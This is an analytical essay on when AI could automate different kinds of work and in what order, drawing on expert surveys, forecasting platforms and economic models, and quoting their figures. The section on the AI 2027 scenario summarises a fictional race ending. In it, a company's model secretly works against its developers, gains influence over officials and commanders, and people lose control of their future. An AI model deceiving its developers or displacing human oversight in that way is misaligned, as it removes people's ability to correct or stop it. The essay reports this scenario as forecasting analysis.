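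Researchers can now measure some of what these surveys asked people to estimate. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from a US Department of Labor database of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models would succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. These results can't confirm or refute the 2018 forecasts, because the study covered only text-based work that a language model could attempt and counted minimally sufficient output as a success, a much lower standard than "better and more cheaply".

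The dates do bear on the order of automation. Mertens and colleagues found that AI has improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few. If that continues, AI should become able to do the paperwork of a claims clerk and a benefits officer at about the same time. Any long gap between automating the two jobs would then have to come from the rest of the work or from slower adoption by governments.

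### Whether to combine the two forecasts

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines the answers. He gives both questions equal weight, although fewer people answered the one about FAOL, and takes the median of all respondents' probability curves. This gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

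He argues for this on practical grounds. Most readers will remember only one date, and if the survey team publishes two, authors will choose between them. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey's preprint. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates and the rest gave neither, so readers mostly see the earlier date. He also points out that the survey team already merges the answers of people who gave years with those of people who gave probabilities, although the two sets of answers differ greatly. A critic who accepts that step needs a reason to reject his.

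The questions may be about different things. Asking for years or for probabilities changes how a respondent expresses a forecast, while "task" and "occupation" may change what the forecast is about. If the FAOL group was thinking of whole jobs, or of adoption, then the combined date of 2073 doesn't refer to any particular event. Adamczewski concedes that one could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided, and he wants the separate results to remain available. He has only moderate confidence that combining them is an improvement, and recommends quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 instead of a single year.

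That range seems a fair way to tell a government how uncertain researchers are about when machines could do all human work. It doesn't help predict the order of automation, because combining the answers about tasks and occupations removes the difference between their dates, which might have shown an order.

### Two medians do not fix an order

If the gap is real, and HLMI and FAOL are separate events with the published dates, the chance that HLMI comes first still depends on how the two dates are related, as it did with the invented dates for the claims clerk and the benefits officer.

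The 2023 forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance within 4 years and 50% within 24. For FAOL the figures are 14 and 93 years. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, can pass through both points. Its spread, σ, is

σ = ln(years to 50% / years to 10%) / 1.2816

because the 10% point of a bell curve lies 1.2816 standard deviations below the middle. For HLMI this gives σ₁ = ln(24/4) / 1.2816 = 1.398, and for FAOL σ₂ = ln(93/14) / 1.2816 = 1.478. The chance that HLMI comes first is then

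P(HLMI first) = Φ( ln(93/24) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) )

Here Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two waiting times. If the dates are independent, ρ is 0, the square root is 2.034, and the fraction is 1.355 / 2.034 = 0.666. Φ(0.666) is about 75%. Other correlations give other answers:

| How the two dates are related | ρ | Chance that HLMI comes first |
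|---|---|---|
| An early date for one always comes with a late date for the other | −1 | 68% |
| Independent | 0 | 75% |
| Moderately related | 0.5 | 83% |
| Closely related | 0.8 | 93% |
| Always move together | 1 | practically 100% |

The lognormal curves approximate the published curves well for early dates but less well for later ones. They reach a 20% chance of HLMI in 2030 and of FAOL in 2050, compared with 2031 and 2051 for the published curves. The lognormal curve for FAOL reaches 80% in about 2345, but the published curve does not reach it until 2843, largely because some respondents think FAOL will take many centuries or never happen. Using the published curve's longer tail would barely change the 75%, since HLMI already comes first in nearly all the cases where FAOL is that late.

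Even if the two dates always move together, which would make their order certain, the lag between them is still uncertain. It is 10 years if both events come at their 10% dates, and more than 450 years if both come at the 90% dates of the lognormal curves.

The two dates seem more likely to be fairly highly correlated than independent, because both depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. The correlation may be lower when one date is for a civilian job and the other is for a military or government job, because laws, budgets and wars can affect one without affecting the other.

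Forecasts for different domains will usually be much closer together than HLMI and FAOL. Suppose economists expect machines to be able to do a claims clerk's job in 10 years, and military officers expect the same for a drone pilot's in 15. With curves as wide as these and independent dates, the clerk's job has only a 58% chance of coming first. A correlation of 0.9 between the dates raises this to 73%. If the dates are independent, the officers' date would have to be nearly fourteen times as far away as the economists' for us to be 90% sure of the order.

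Comparing the economists' dates with the officers' assumes that both groups understood their questions in the same way. Changes to the question moved AI researchers' dates by 17 years in one case and 69 in another, so such changes could easily produce a five-year difference between economists and officers.

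## Forecasts of a gradual spread through the economy

The surveys of AI researchers cover only when machines could do a job. Many economists and some computer scientists expect employers to take a long time after that to put the machines to work. They expect AI to change office work first, because it handles text far better than physical objects. They also expect people to keep working in most occupations for decades or permanently. If they are right, claims clerks will lose their leverage slowly, and drone pilots and benefits officers will probably have years of warning.

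### Why adoption could take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually. They accept that AI will transform the economy, but call it "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide whether to use the products, and use spreads as organizations, habits and laws change. Each step limits how fast AI can spread, so a sudden improvement in what models can do need not cause a sudden change in how people work.

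Forecasters who expect a gradual spread cite electrification as one precedent. Electric power did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. An insurer that gives its claims clerks an AI system but keeps all its old forms and approval steps may also gain little.

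Early figures on the use of generative AI fit this account. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used it, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. By May 2026, only 15% of US workers used AI daily, according to Metaculus. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* reports that language models could in theory speed up a much broader range of tasks than people have been observed using them for at work.

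Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where errors are dangerous. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals based on predictions, including predictions of crime and child maltreatment. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked variables. They argue that this is mainly because nobody can foresee all the ways a complex model might fail. A tool from the health-software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis in testing, but it missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing came partly from diagnoses doctors had already made.

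Since public agencies make many such decisions, the argument implies that modern AI will be used for a benefits officer's rulings later than for a claims clerk's routine payments. But administration can still be automated quickly without modern AI. An agency that lets a simple regression decide which families to investigate has already taken some discretion away from its officials, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that such systems have proliferated.

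The same reasoning suggests that armies will automate supply and planning before decisions to fire, where an error can kill the wrong people and realistic practice is hard to arrange. The argument is weaker for armies, because limits on the speed of adoption depend on somebody being able to insist on waiting, as a medical regulator can with an unproven device. A general whose enemy already uses unproven machines may think it is more dangerous to wait than to use them too.

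Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that full automation might never come. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines don't yet do, some of it new, so the tasks that machines would have to master keep changing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of many jobs. Their argument holds only if people stay better or cheaper at something, or if societies insist on human control. It will not persuade someone who expects machines to learn each new task as fast as people invent it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such fast scenarios but do not give a probability that they are wrong.

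### The expert panel's forecasts

The expert panel LEAP can be used to check how widely specialists share this view. When it launched in 2025, it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The public's median was 10%. The experts' median forecast was that white-collar employment would still grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued.

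In spring 2026 the panel also gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much as the human labor it replaces. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

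People often quote 2050 without the condition attached to it. Given agreement before 2100, the experts' forecast is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the even-odds date is in the late 2050s. (This treats the medians of separate questions as one person's forecast, which is only roughly right.)

The definition covers the claims clerk's work and nearly all of the benefits officer's, but not a soldier's on patrol. The drone pilot is a borderline case because the pilot works at a screen but controls a physical aircraft. The forecast therefore gives no date for the automation of all labor or of an army. It doesn't forecast adoption either, because few insurers would replace a clerk with a system that costs five times as much.

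The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave an earlier date, 2042, for machines that do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. Part of the difference may be that LEAP requires a majority of panelists to agree that a system qualifies, which experts could argue about for years.

Some evidence suggests that the panel expects too little progress in the short run. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR, which runs this test, added a model that reached 3.1 hours. The test measures capability only in software, so the panel could underestimate progress on it and still be right about how slowly employers will adopt AI.

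### Asking experts what experts will say

LEAP settles some questions by asking panelists later what they think has happened. This is useful when no statistic measures the outcome, but it caused confusion in the first wave. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of panelists would choose each as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's summary presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

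A critic objected that respondents could not tell which of these two figures to give. One respondent might see a 51% chance of a breakthrough so dramatic that every panelist would choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of hardly any progress. The most likely share of panelists choosing "rapid" would then be 100%, while the average over both possibilities would be 0.51 × 100% + 0.49 × 0% = 51%. Another respondent might be sure that progress will be hard to classify and that 23% of panelists will call it rapid. That respondent would answer 23% without thinking that any outcome had a 23% chance.

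The institute corrects this in its newer wording. For AGI, it now asks for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, an event that either happens or doesn't. It is best not to compare the first wave's 23% with ordinary probabilities.

### What economists expect from the same technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns what happens after AI becomes capable, so a relevant survey has to separate AI's capability from its effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave a probability for each of three levels of AI capability in 2030, then forecast the economy, both overall and assuming each level had been reached.

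In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person up to five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all paralegals, customer-service agents and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. According to the instructions, the scenarios describe what AI and robots would be able to do, and regulation or social norms might delay their use.

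| Average probability by 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The AI specialists also thought the rapid scenario the least likely, and the middle half of them gave it between 5% and 20%.

The main forecast about work was of the labor-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The US rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The table gives each group's median forecast.

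| Participation rate | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

In the slow scenario, the economists expected 61.5% in 2030 and 59.2% in 2050. Their forecast for the moderate scenario lies between the slow and the rapid ones. (A chart in the paper gives 59.1% instead of 59.3% for rapid progress in 2030.)

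Much of the expected decline in participation is due to an aging population, not AI. To estimate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared the slow and rapid scenarios. Participation falls from 62% in early 2026 to 55.0% in 2050 under rapid progress, but only to 59.2% under slow progress. The difference of 4.2 points is about 60% of the 7-point fall in the rapid scenario. Among 270 million adults, that is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million.

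These are small numbers for a world in which machines have been able to do all clerical work since 2030. In explaining their participation forecasts, the economists most often mentioned job losses to AI, workers retraining and moving to other jobs, demographic change and past participation rates. They cited slow adoption more in explaining their forecasts of economic growth. Their most common reason for expecting only modest growth was that AI would spread late and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. The economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario than the medians suggest. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probability distributions, about one-seventh of the probability fell below a participation rate of 45% in 2050. Disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different views of what capable AI would do to the economy, and less from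 different views of how fast AI would improve.

Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and region changed the long-range participation forecasts noticeably, but the change was much smaller than the respondents' uncertainty.

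The economists expected less use of AI than LEAP's experts did, with generative AI assisting with 10% of work hours in 2030, or 24% under rapid progress.

### Which jobs economists expect to shrink

The same survey includes a rare comparison between soldiers and clerks. Each respondent saw 10 of 43 occupational groups, ranked them by expected change in employment between 2025 and 2030, and marked which would grow. Economists most often predicted growth for personal care and service workers, health professionals and the armed forces. They most often predicted decline for keyboard clerks, other clerical staff, machine operators and assemblers.

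This appears to put clerks well ahead of soldiers, but a growing army is poor evidence of slow military automation, because a government that fears a war may hire soldiers and automate at the same time. Each of the 69 economists saw only 10 groups, so about 16 judged any one group. The list also combines public and private office staff, so it doesn't distinguish benefits officers from claims clerks.

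The economists' forecasts support early job losses for clerks, but not for office workers in general. They expected white-collar jobs to rise slightly from 20.4% of the labor force in 2025 to 22% in 2050, and to stay at about 20% even under rapid progress. They expected skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from about 13% to 11%, or to 8% under rapid progress. Older kinds of automation have been shrinking industrial work for decades, and the economists may largely be extending that trend. Under rapid progress, superforecasters expected white-collar work to fall to 16% of the labor force, and AI specialists expected it to fall to 18%.

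### Occupations on the Labor Hub

Forecasters on Metaculus also predict employment in individual occupations. The next table shows their median forecasts of the change in US employment from 2025, as Metaculus (2026) reported them on October 18. A dash means Metaculus has no forecast for that year, and the last column gives the 25th to 75th percentile range.

| Occupation | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | Middle half, 2035 |
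|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Office** | | | | |
| Financial specialists | −0.6% | −3.7% | −12.9% | −31.6% to +3.7% |
| Software developers | −1.1% | −6.6% | −11.0% | −31.1% to +6.2% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | – | −4.4% | −10.3% | −27.2% to +2.1% |
| Services sales representatives | −0.7% | −3.9% | −10.2% | −24.4% to +2.3% |
| General managers | – | −3.2% | −5.0% | −17.7% to +8.7% |
| **Manual** | | | | |
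| Laborers and movers | – | −3.1% | −9.2% | −25.1% to +4.4% |
| Janitors and cleaners | – | −2.0% | −6.8% | −24.0% to +3.5% |
| Construction workers | – | +3.5% | −1.1% | −15.6% to +11.9% |
| **Mostly public sector** | | | | |
| K-12 teachers | – | −1.0% | −4.8% | −13.2% to +2.6% |
| Law enforcement | – | +0.2% | +2.1% | −6.6% to +11.5% |

Office jobs have the worst forecasts on the whole, but not by much. The medians for financial specialists and for laborers and movers are less than a percentage point apart in 2030 and less than four points apart in 2035. For nearly every occupation in the table, the middle half of the 2035 forecast ranges from decline to growth, so the exact ranking means little.

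Some forecasters explain in their comments why they expect manual jobs to last a little longer. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Ľuboš Saloky describes humanoid robots as experimental, slow and costly, and Yann Riviere adds that replacing seven million workers would take a very large number of robots. Nathan Metzger disagrees and expects several companies to sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. If he is right, warehouse work could be automated only a few years after office work.

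The public jobs have better employment forecasts, but teachers and police officers are unusual public employees. Forecasters expect parents and schools to want a person in the classroom, a preference that hardly applies to people who process disability claims. The Hub has no forecast for soldiers or government clerks. Law enforcement is its closest match to the people who can refuse a government's orders, and forecasters expect slightly more law enforcement workers in 2035 than in 2025.

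Forecasters also expect AI use to spread much faster than jobs disappear. Their median forecast is that 53% of US workers will use AI daily in 2030 and 66% in 2035, while their median forecast in October was that total employment in 2035 will be 3.3% below its 2025 level. If AI stops improving on benchmarks, they expect employment to fall by only 0.8% by 2035, so they attribute about 2.5 percentage points of the decline to further progress in AI.

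In Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, Patrick Molgaard notes that employment of photo-processing workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had made their task nearly obsolete. He takes this as a sign that displacement is slow. But few claims clerks would consider that pace slow if AI became able to replace them in 2030 and their numbers halved by 2035.

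In the first round of forecasts, earlier in 2026, forecasters expected the numbers of teachers and restaurant servers to grow by 2035, but they now expect both to fall. Only about 30 to 55 people made forecasts for each occupation, so a few newcomers could shift a median.

### Three speeds of adoption

Surveys and platforms report what people expect but don't show how the use of AI leads to job losses. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models this for the US up to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. Anthropic, an AI developer, published the work through the Anthropic Institute, and its *What will our economic future look like?* credits the model to the company's own economics team.

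Anthropic has a commercial interest in what people expect of AI, but its staff don't all expect the same thing. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of the co-authors, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of heavy white-collar job losses. Korinek and colleagues give the scenarios no probabilities, and McCrory told Axios that they "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026).

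In the model, AI affects only the tasks of cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62.4% of workers. It doesn't affect the tasks of other workers, such as electricians, drivers and police officers. The share of all work done with AI is the share of tasks that AI can affect (*m*) times the share of occasions on which people use it for those tasks (*d*). In the extreme scenario, this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all work, or 48% of cognitive work. AI does nine-tenths of the work done with AI without a worker, so it fully automates about 43% of cognitive work.

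If *a* is the productivity gain on each affected task, measured in logarithms, and labor earns 60% of income, the economy's overall productivity gain is roughly

gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

For the substantial scenario, this gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 3.2%, close to the 3.1% in the full simulation. GDP rises more, by 8.3%, because higher returns lead investors to build more computing capacity and other capital.

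Unemployment depends on what happens to the displaced workers. Pay in cognitive jobs falls only gradually, so firms cut jobs as well as pay. A laid-off claims clerk then has to look for work, often in an unfamiliar occupation. In the extreme scenario, an hour the clerk spends looking for a job in the other group of occupations is only 4% as effective as an hour spent by someone already in that group, compared with 17% in normal times. Employers in that group also need time to create openings.

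| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Cognitive work fully automated | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Pay in other occupations, relative to no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

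The first two rows follow from the scenarios' assumptions, and the others are results of the simulation. Without AI, growth would be 2%, the labor share 60% and unemployment 3.8%.

The extreme scenario requires very fast adoption. Korinek and colleagues' starting values for mid-2026 imply that people did about 1.4% of all work with AI, so the share would have to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years. Karger's economists considered a rapid scenario with AI at least as capable, but still expected annual growth of about 3.3% and unemployment of 6% in 2030. Different assumptions about how quickly employers adopt AI and how much they gain from it probably explain most of the gap between 3.3% and 15.4% growth.

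Korinek and colleagues assume that office work will be automated first, so their model is not evidence for that order. They stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics. Claims clerks and benefits officers are both in the cognitive group, so they are automated at the same pace in the model, with no allowance for government automating more slowly. The list of occupations has no separate entry for soldiers.

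The model does show how early automation of offices might affect everyone else. In the extreme scenario, the labor share drops by 15 percentage points before any police officer is replaced, so much of the tax base moves from wages to capital while the state still needs people to enforce its laws. Workers outside offices also become scarce, and their pay rises by a third. If police and military pay rose at the same rate, the people in those jobs would have more leverage for a time, and governments would have a stronger reason to replace them with machines.

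## Scenarios in which automated AI research brings the rest within a few years

The forecasts of a gradual spread would be harder to defend if AI took over the research that improves AI. Progress could then become so fast that insurers, armies and ministries all gain access to capable machines within the same year or two. Job losses among claims clerks would then give drone pilots and benefits officers little warning.

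### How automated research could speed up progress

The argument starts with a feedback loop. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and these then improve the software again. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this loop can sustain itself without extra chips only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Estimates from past research suggest that the return could be lower, but there is a good chance it is higher.

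A simple model shows how much depends on the return. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that the amount it does each month is proportional to the quality of the software. Each doubling of quality then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, software becomes 32 times as good after 20 months when *r* is 1.5, after 30 months when *r* is 1, and after 59 months when *r* is 0.7.

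Real research would run into other limits, above all a shortage of chips for experiments. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, allows for this. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. By September they improve about 50 times as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues set the date of each milestone by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it, then shortening that time according to how much AI speeds up the work. A step that would take people four years takes about two months if research goes 25 times as fast.

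### The order in *AI 2027*

The scenario has two endings, which split after a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model in the race ending, and 6–4 to stop and rebuild in the slowdown ending. The table gives the main events in each domain. A dash means the scenario describes no major change.

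| | AI research | Civilian jobs | Government decisions | Military | Robot production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the vote** | | | | | |
| 2026 | Algorithms improve 50% faster | Turmoil for junior programmers | – | Pentagon slowly buys more AI for cyber operations and data analysis | – |
| January to October 2027 | AI does all coding (March), then all research (August) | AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 (October) | – | President doubts that AI is safe in command networks (August) | – |
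| **Race ending** | | | | | |
| November to December 2027 | AI far surpasses people at every cognitive task | – | Cabinet members and leading legislators consult AI | Military leaders consult AI | – |
| 2028 | – | Public release, then widespread job losses | AI manages the economic transition | Commanders accept taking people out of the loop | 1 million robots a month by December |
| 2029 | – | Nearly all human work is obsolete | Leaders only go through the motions | US and China end their arms race on terms proposed by AI | Factory zones spread around the world |
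| **Slowdown ending** | | | | | |
| November 2027 to February 2028 | Rebuilt AI starts out weaker, then overtakes the old model | Job losses accelerate | President asks AI for advice on foreign policy | – | Conversion of car factories begins |
| April to July 2028 | AI far surpasses people in every domain (April) | Public release (May) | AI steers talks with China | Pentagon gets first priority for new robots | 1 million a month projected by mid-year |
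| October 2028 to 2029 | – | Almost all work is a few years from automation | AI manages the economic transition and helps approve medicines | Arms buildup slows after a treaty | Robots become common |

AI research is automated first in both endings. In the race ending, senior officials start to rely on AI about four months after it can do all AI research, and commanders take people out of the decision loop after about a year. Robot production reaches a million a month after 16 months, and nearly all human work is obsolete a little over two years after AI research is automated. In the slowdown ending, the president asks for AI advice after six months and the Pentagon receives its first robots after about nine, but the last civilian jobs remain into the early 2030s.

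Some civilian work is therefore automated early in this scenario and some late. Programmers feel the effects in 2026, before any official does, while manual workers are among the last to be replaced. Whether "the economy" leads or lags depends on which part of it is meant.

The early date for government reflects AI's influence as an adviser to ministers and generals. *AI 2027* says almost nothing about the officials below them, such as those who handle benefits claims. Its closest example is a drug regulator that has AI bureaucrats by October 2028. The rest of the administration could still consist largely of people when AI is already advising those at the top.

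The race ending of AI 2027 is a problem for the idea that people keep their influence for as long as the state needs their work. In it, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their own future. In October, unemployment is only one percentage point higher than a year earlier. Most clerks, pilots and officials still have their jobs in December, and people could probably still shut the AI down. They don't try, because GDP is soaring and the AI's advice seems excellent. If events went this way, slow automation of the military or the civil service would protect people only if they noticed in time that they had a reason to use their leverage.

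### Revisions and events so far

In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 was their modal year, meaning the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. Readers often mistake 2027 for the median, the date they considered as likely as not. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think the milestone will probably come after 2030.

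The scenario reaches the superhuman coder milestone in March 2027, but Lifland's median forecast for it was 2030 at the time of publication. In July 2025 the team updated its forecast, which moved the median another year and a half later. If the coder arrived in 2030 and the intervals between later events stayed the same, nearly all human work would be obsolete by about 2033 in the race ending. These revisions delay the start of the sequence without changing its order.

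The scenario's pace is also uncertain. AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task during 2027, but Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, it would take five years. Employers, generals and ministries would then have time to adopt the intermediate models, and the order in which they automate would depend much more on budgets and laws.

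*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code, which fits the scenario's account of coding as the first research task to be automated. US unemployment has not risen materially, as Anthropic's Peter McCrory has pointed out. This also fits the scenario, which predicts hardly any rise before late 2027, but it is weak evidence because forecasters of a gradual spread would expect the same.

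AI appears to be behind the scenario's schedule, judging by the length of the tasks it can complete. In the scenario, by March 2027 AI can complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. The best model METR had measured by May 2026 could complete tasks that take 3.1 hours at that reliability. If that length doubled every four months, the pace Kokotajlo and colleagues report for the period since 2024, it would reach about 18 hours by March 2027. To reach 2,000 hours, a full working year, by then, it would have to double roughly every month.

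The expert panel LEAP expects slower progress than either. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, while its median superforecaster expects this by 2028. On a scale of social impact devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, experts still gave an average chance of 24% that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as agriculture did, and 11% that it will matter as much as the rise of humans. The expected impact had risen among the experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier.

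### Research first or ordinary work first

In 2025, writers at the research group Epoch AI argued for a different order, in which AI automates much of ordinary work before it fully automates research. They also expected automating ordinary work to matter more for economic growth. Research takes a wide range of skills, they reasoned. A researcher chooses problems, notices when an experiment has gone wrong for an unexpected reason, and persuades colleagues to change direction. A system that can do this should already be able to do ordinary work such as settling insurance claims. Researchers are also a small part of the workforce, so replacing them adds less to output directly than replacing everyone else does.

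The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 seem to agree about the order, since they expected their own occupation to be automated much later than truck driving or retail sales. *AI 2027* relies on the fact that a computer can check code automatically, unlike most office work, which makes coding easy to train for. Deciding what to study is harder to train because the results take longer to come in, and in the scenario people still contribute such judgment in June 2027. Removing them at that point would halve the speed of OpenBrain's research.

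The two views differ less than they seem to, because Epoch's writers consider when AI can do a researcher's whole job, and the feedback loop can start before then. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's algorithms are already improving ten times as fast in June 2027 as they would without AI, with people still helping. A company could therefore get most of the acceleration before its AI could fully replace a researcher.

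OpenBrain's choices also affect the order. It keeps its best models for its own research and releases a cheaper one to the public only in July 2027, a month before AI can do all AI research. The public model is better than a typical OpenBrain employee, so much office work can be automated at about the same time as research. Research leads mainly because the company that builds the AI is also the first to use it. A company that needed revenue more urgently might sell its best model at once, which would affect claims clerks sooner, and benefits officers too if their agency could buy it.

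The order Epoch's writers argue for seems safer for people who want to keep some influence over their government, because office job losses would give them an early warning. If AI research is automated first, the most important change happens inside a few companies, and the public may learn of it from a whistleblower.

### Robots as the main obstacle

Automated research would help most in automating work that software can do alone. Replacing soldiers on patrol, warehouse workers and electricians also requires robots, which have to learn from physical experience and be manufactured.

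Data for training robots is scarce. Language models train on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), while the largest robot datasets contain about a million episodes, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026). An episode is a complete record of what a robot saw and did during one task. Simulated data is cheaper but often misses the unpredictability of real places, so engineers need real data to correct it. Humanoid robots are also still expensive, at average prices of up to $200,000 in 2024, and have short battery lives. Some are ready for simple assembly and inspection in factories where they deal only with objects. Looking after an elderly person at home requires much more dexterity and much stronger guarantees of safety.

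In *AI 2027*, AI systems overcome these obstacles by designing the robots. By 2028 they need far less real-world experience than human engineers would, and they have better simulations. They also have data from large fleets of robots that several companies operate by 2027. Fleets of that size by 2027 look doubtful so far. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that customers bought most of them for research or marketing.

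### The industrial explosion

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the Oxford research institute Forethought, argues that advanced AI could also set off an "industrial explosion", in which machines build the factories that build more machines. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they broadly agree, and their scenario describes how it might work. In it, governments set up special economic zones and waive most regulations inside them. AI first directs human workers, telling them through phones and augmented-reality glasses where to fit each part. The workers convert existing factories to make robots, and the robots help build better factories, which make more advanced robots.

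In the first stage, the zones still need human workers, and people who have lost their jobs elsewhere, perhaps including some claims clerks, move there for very high pay. They have some bargaining power while robots are scarce, but the factories they are building will make the robots that replace them.

To estimate how quickly such an economy could double, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider how long a car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars. Tesla's Shanghai factory has a floor area of 4.5 million square feet and makes about 750,000 cars a year, weighing some two tons each. If the building weighed as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, which is surely too much, it would weigh

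365,000 tons × 4.5 / 2.77 ≈ 590,000 tons

where 365,000 tons is the weight of the Empire State Building and 2.77 million square feet is its area. The factory turns out 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it produces its own weight in under five months.

This is a poor guide on its own, because a car factory can't reproduce itself. It buys steel, glass and electronics from suppliers whose buildings and machines would also have to double. Binder's estimate accounts for this. In an interview summarized in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, he describes using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to work out how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if labor were free. He finds that it could double about once a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years.

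One doubling a year is more plausible than the much faster rates that Kokotajlo and colleagues also consider, some of which are based on how quickly algae multiply. But that rate applies to an economy in which robots can already do all the physical work, so it is no guide to how long it would take to get there.

### How long seven million robots would take

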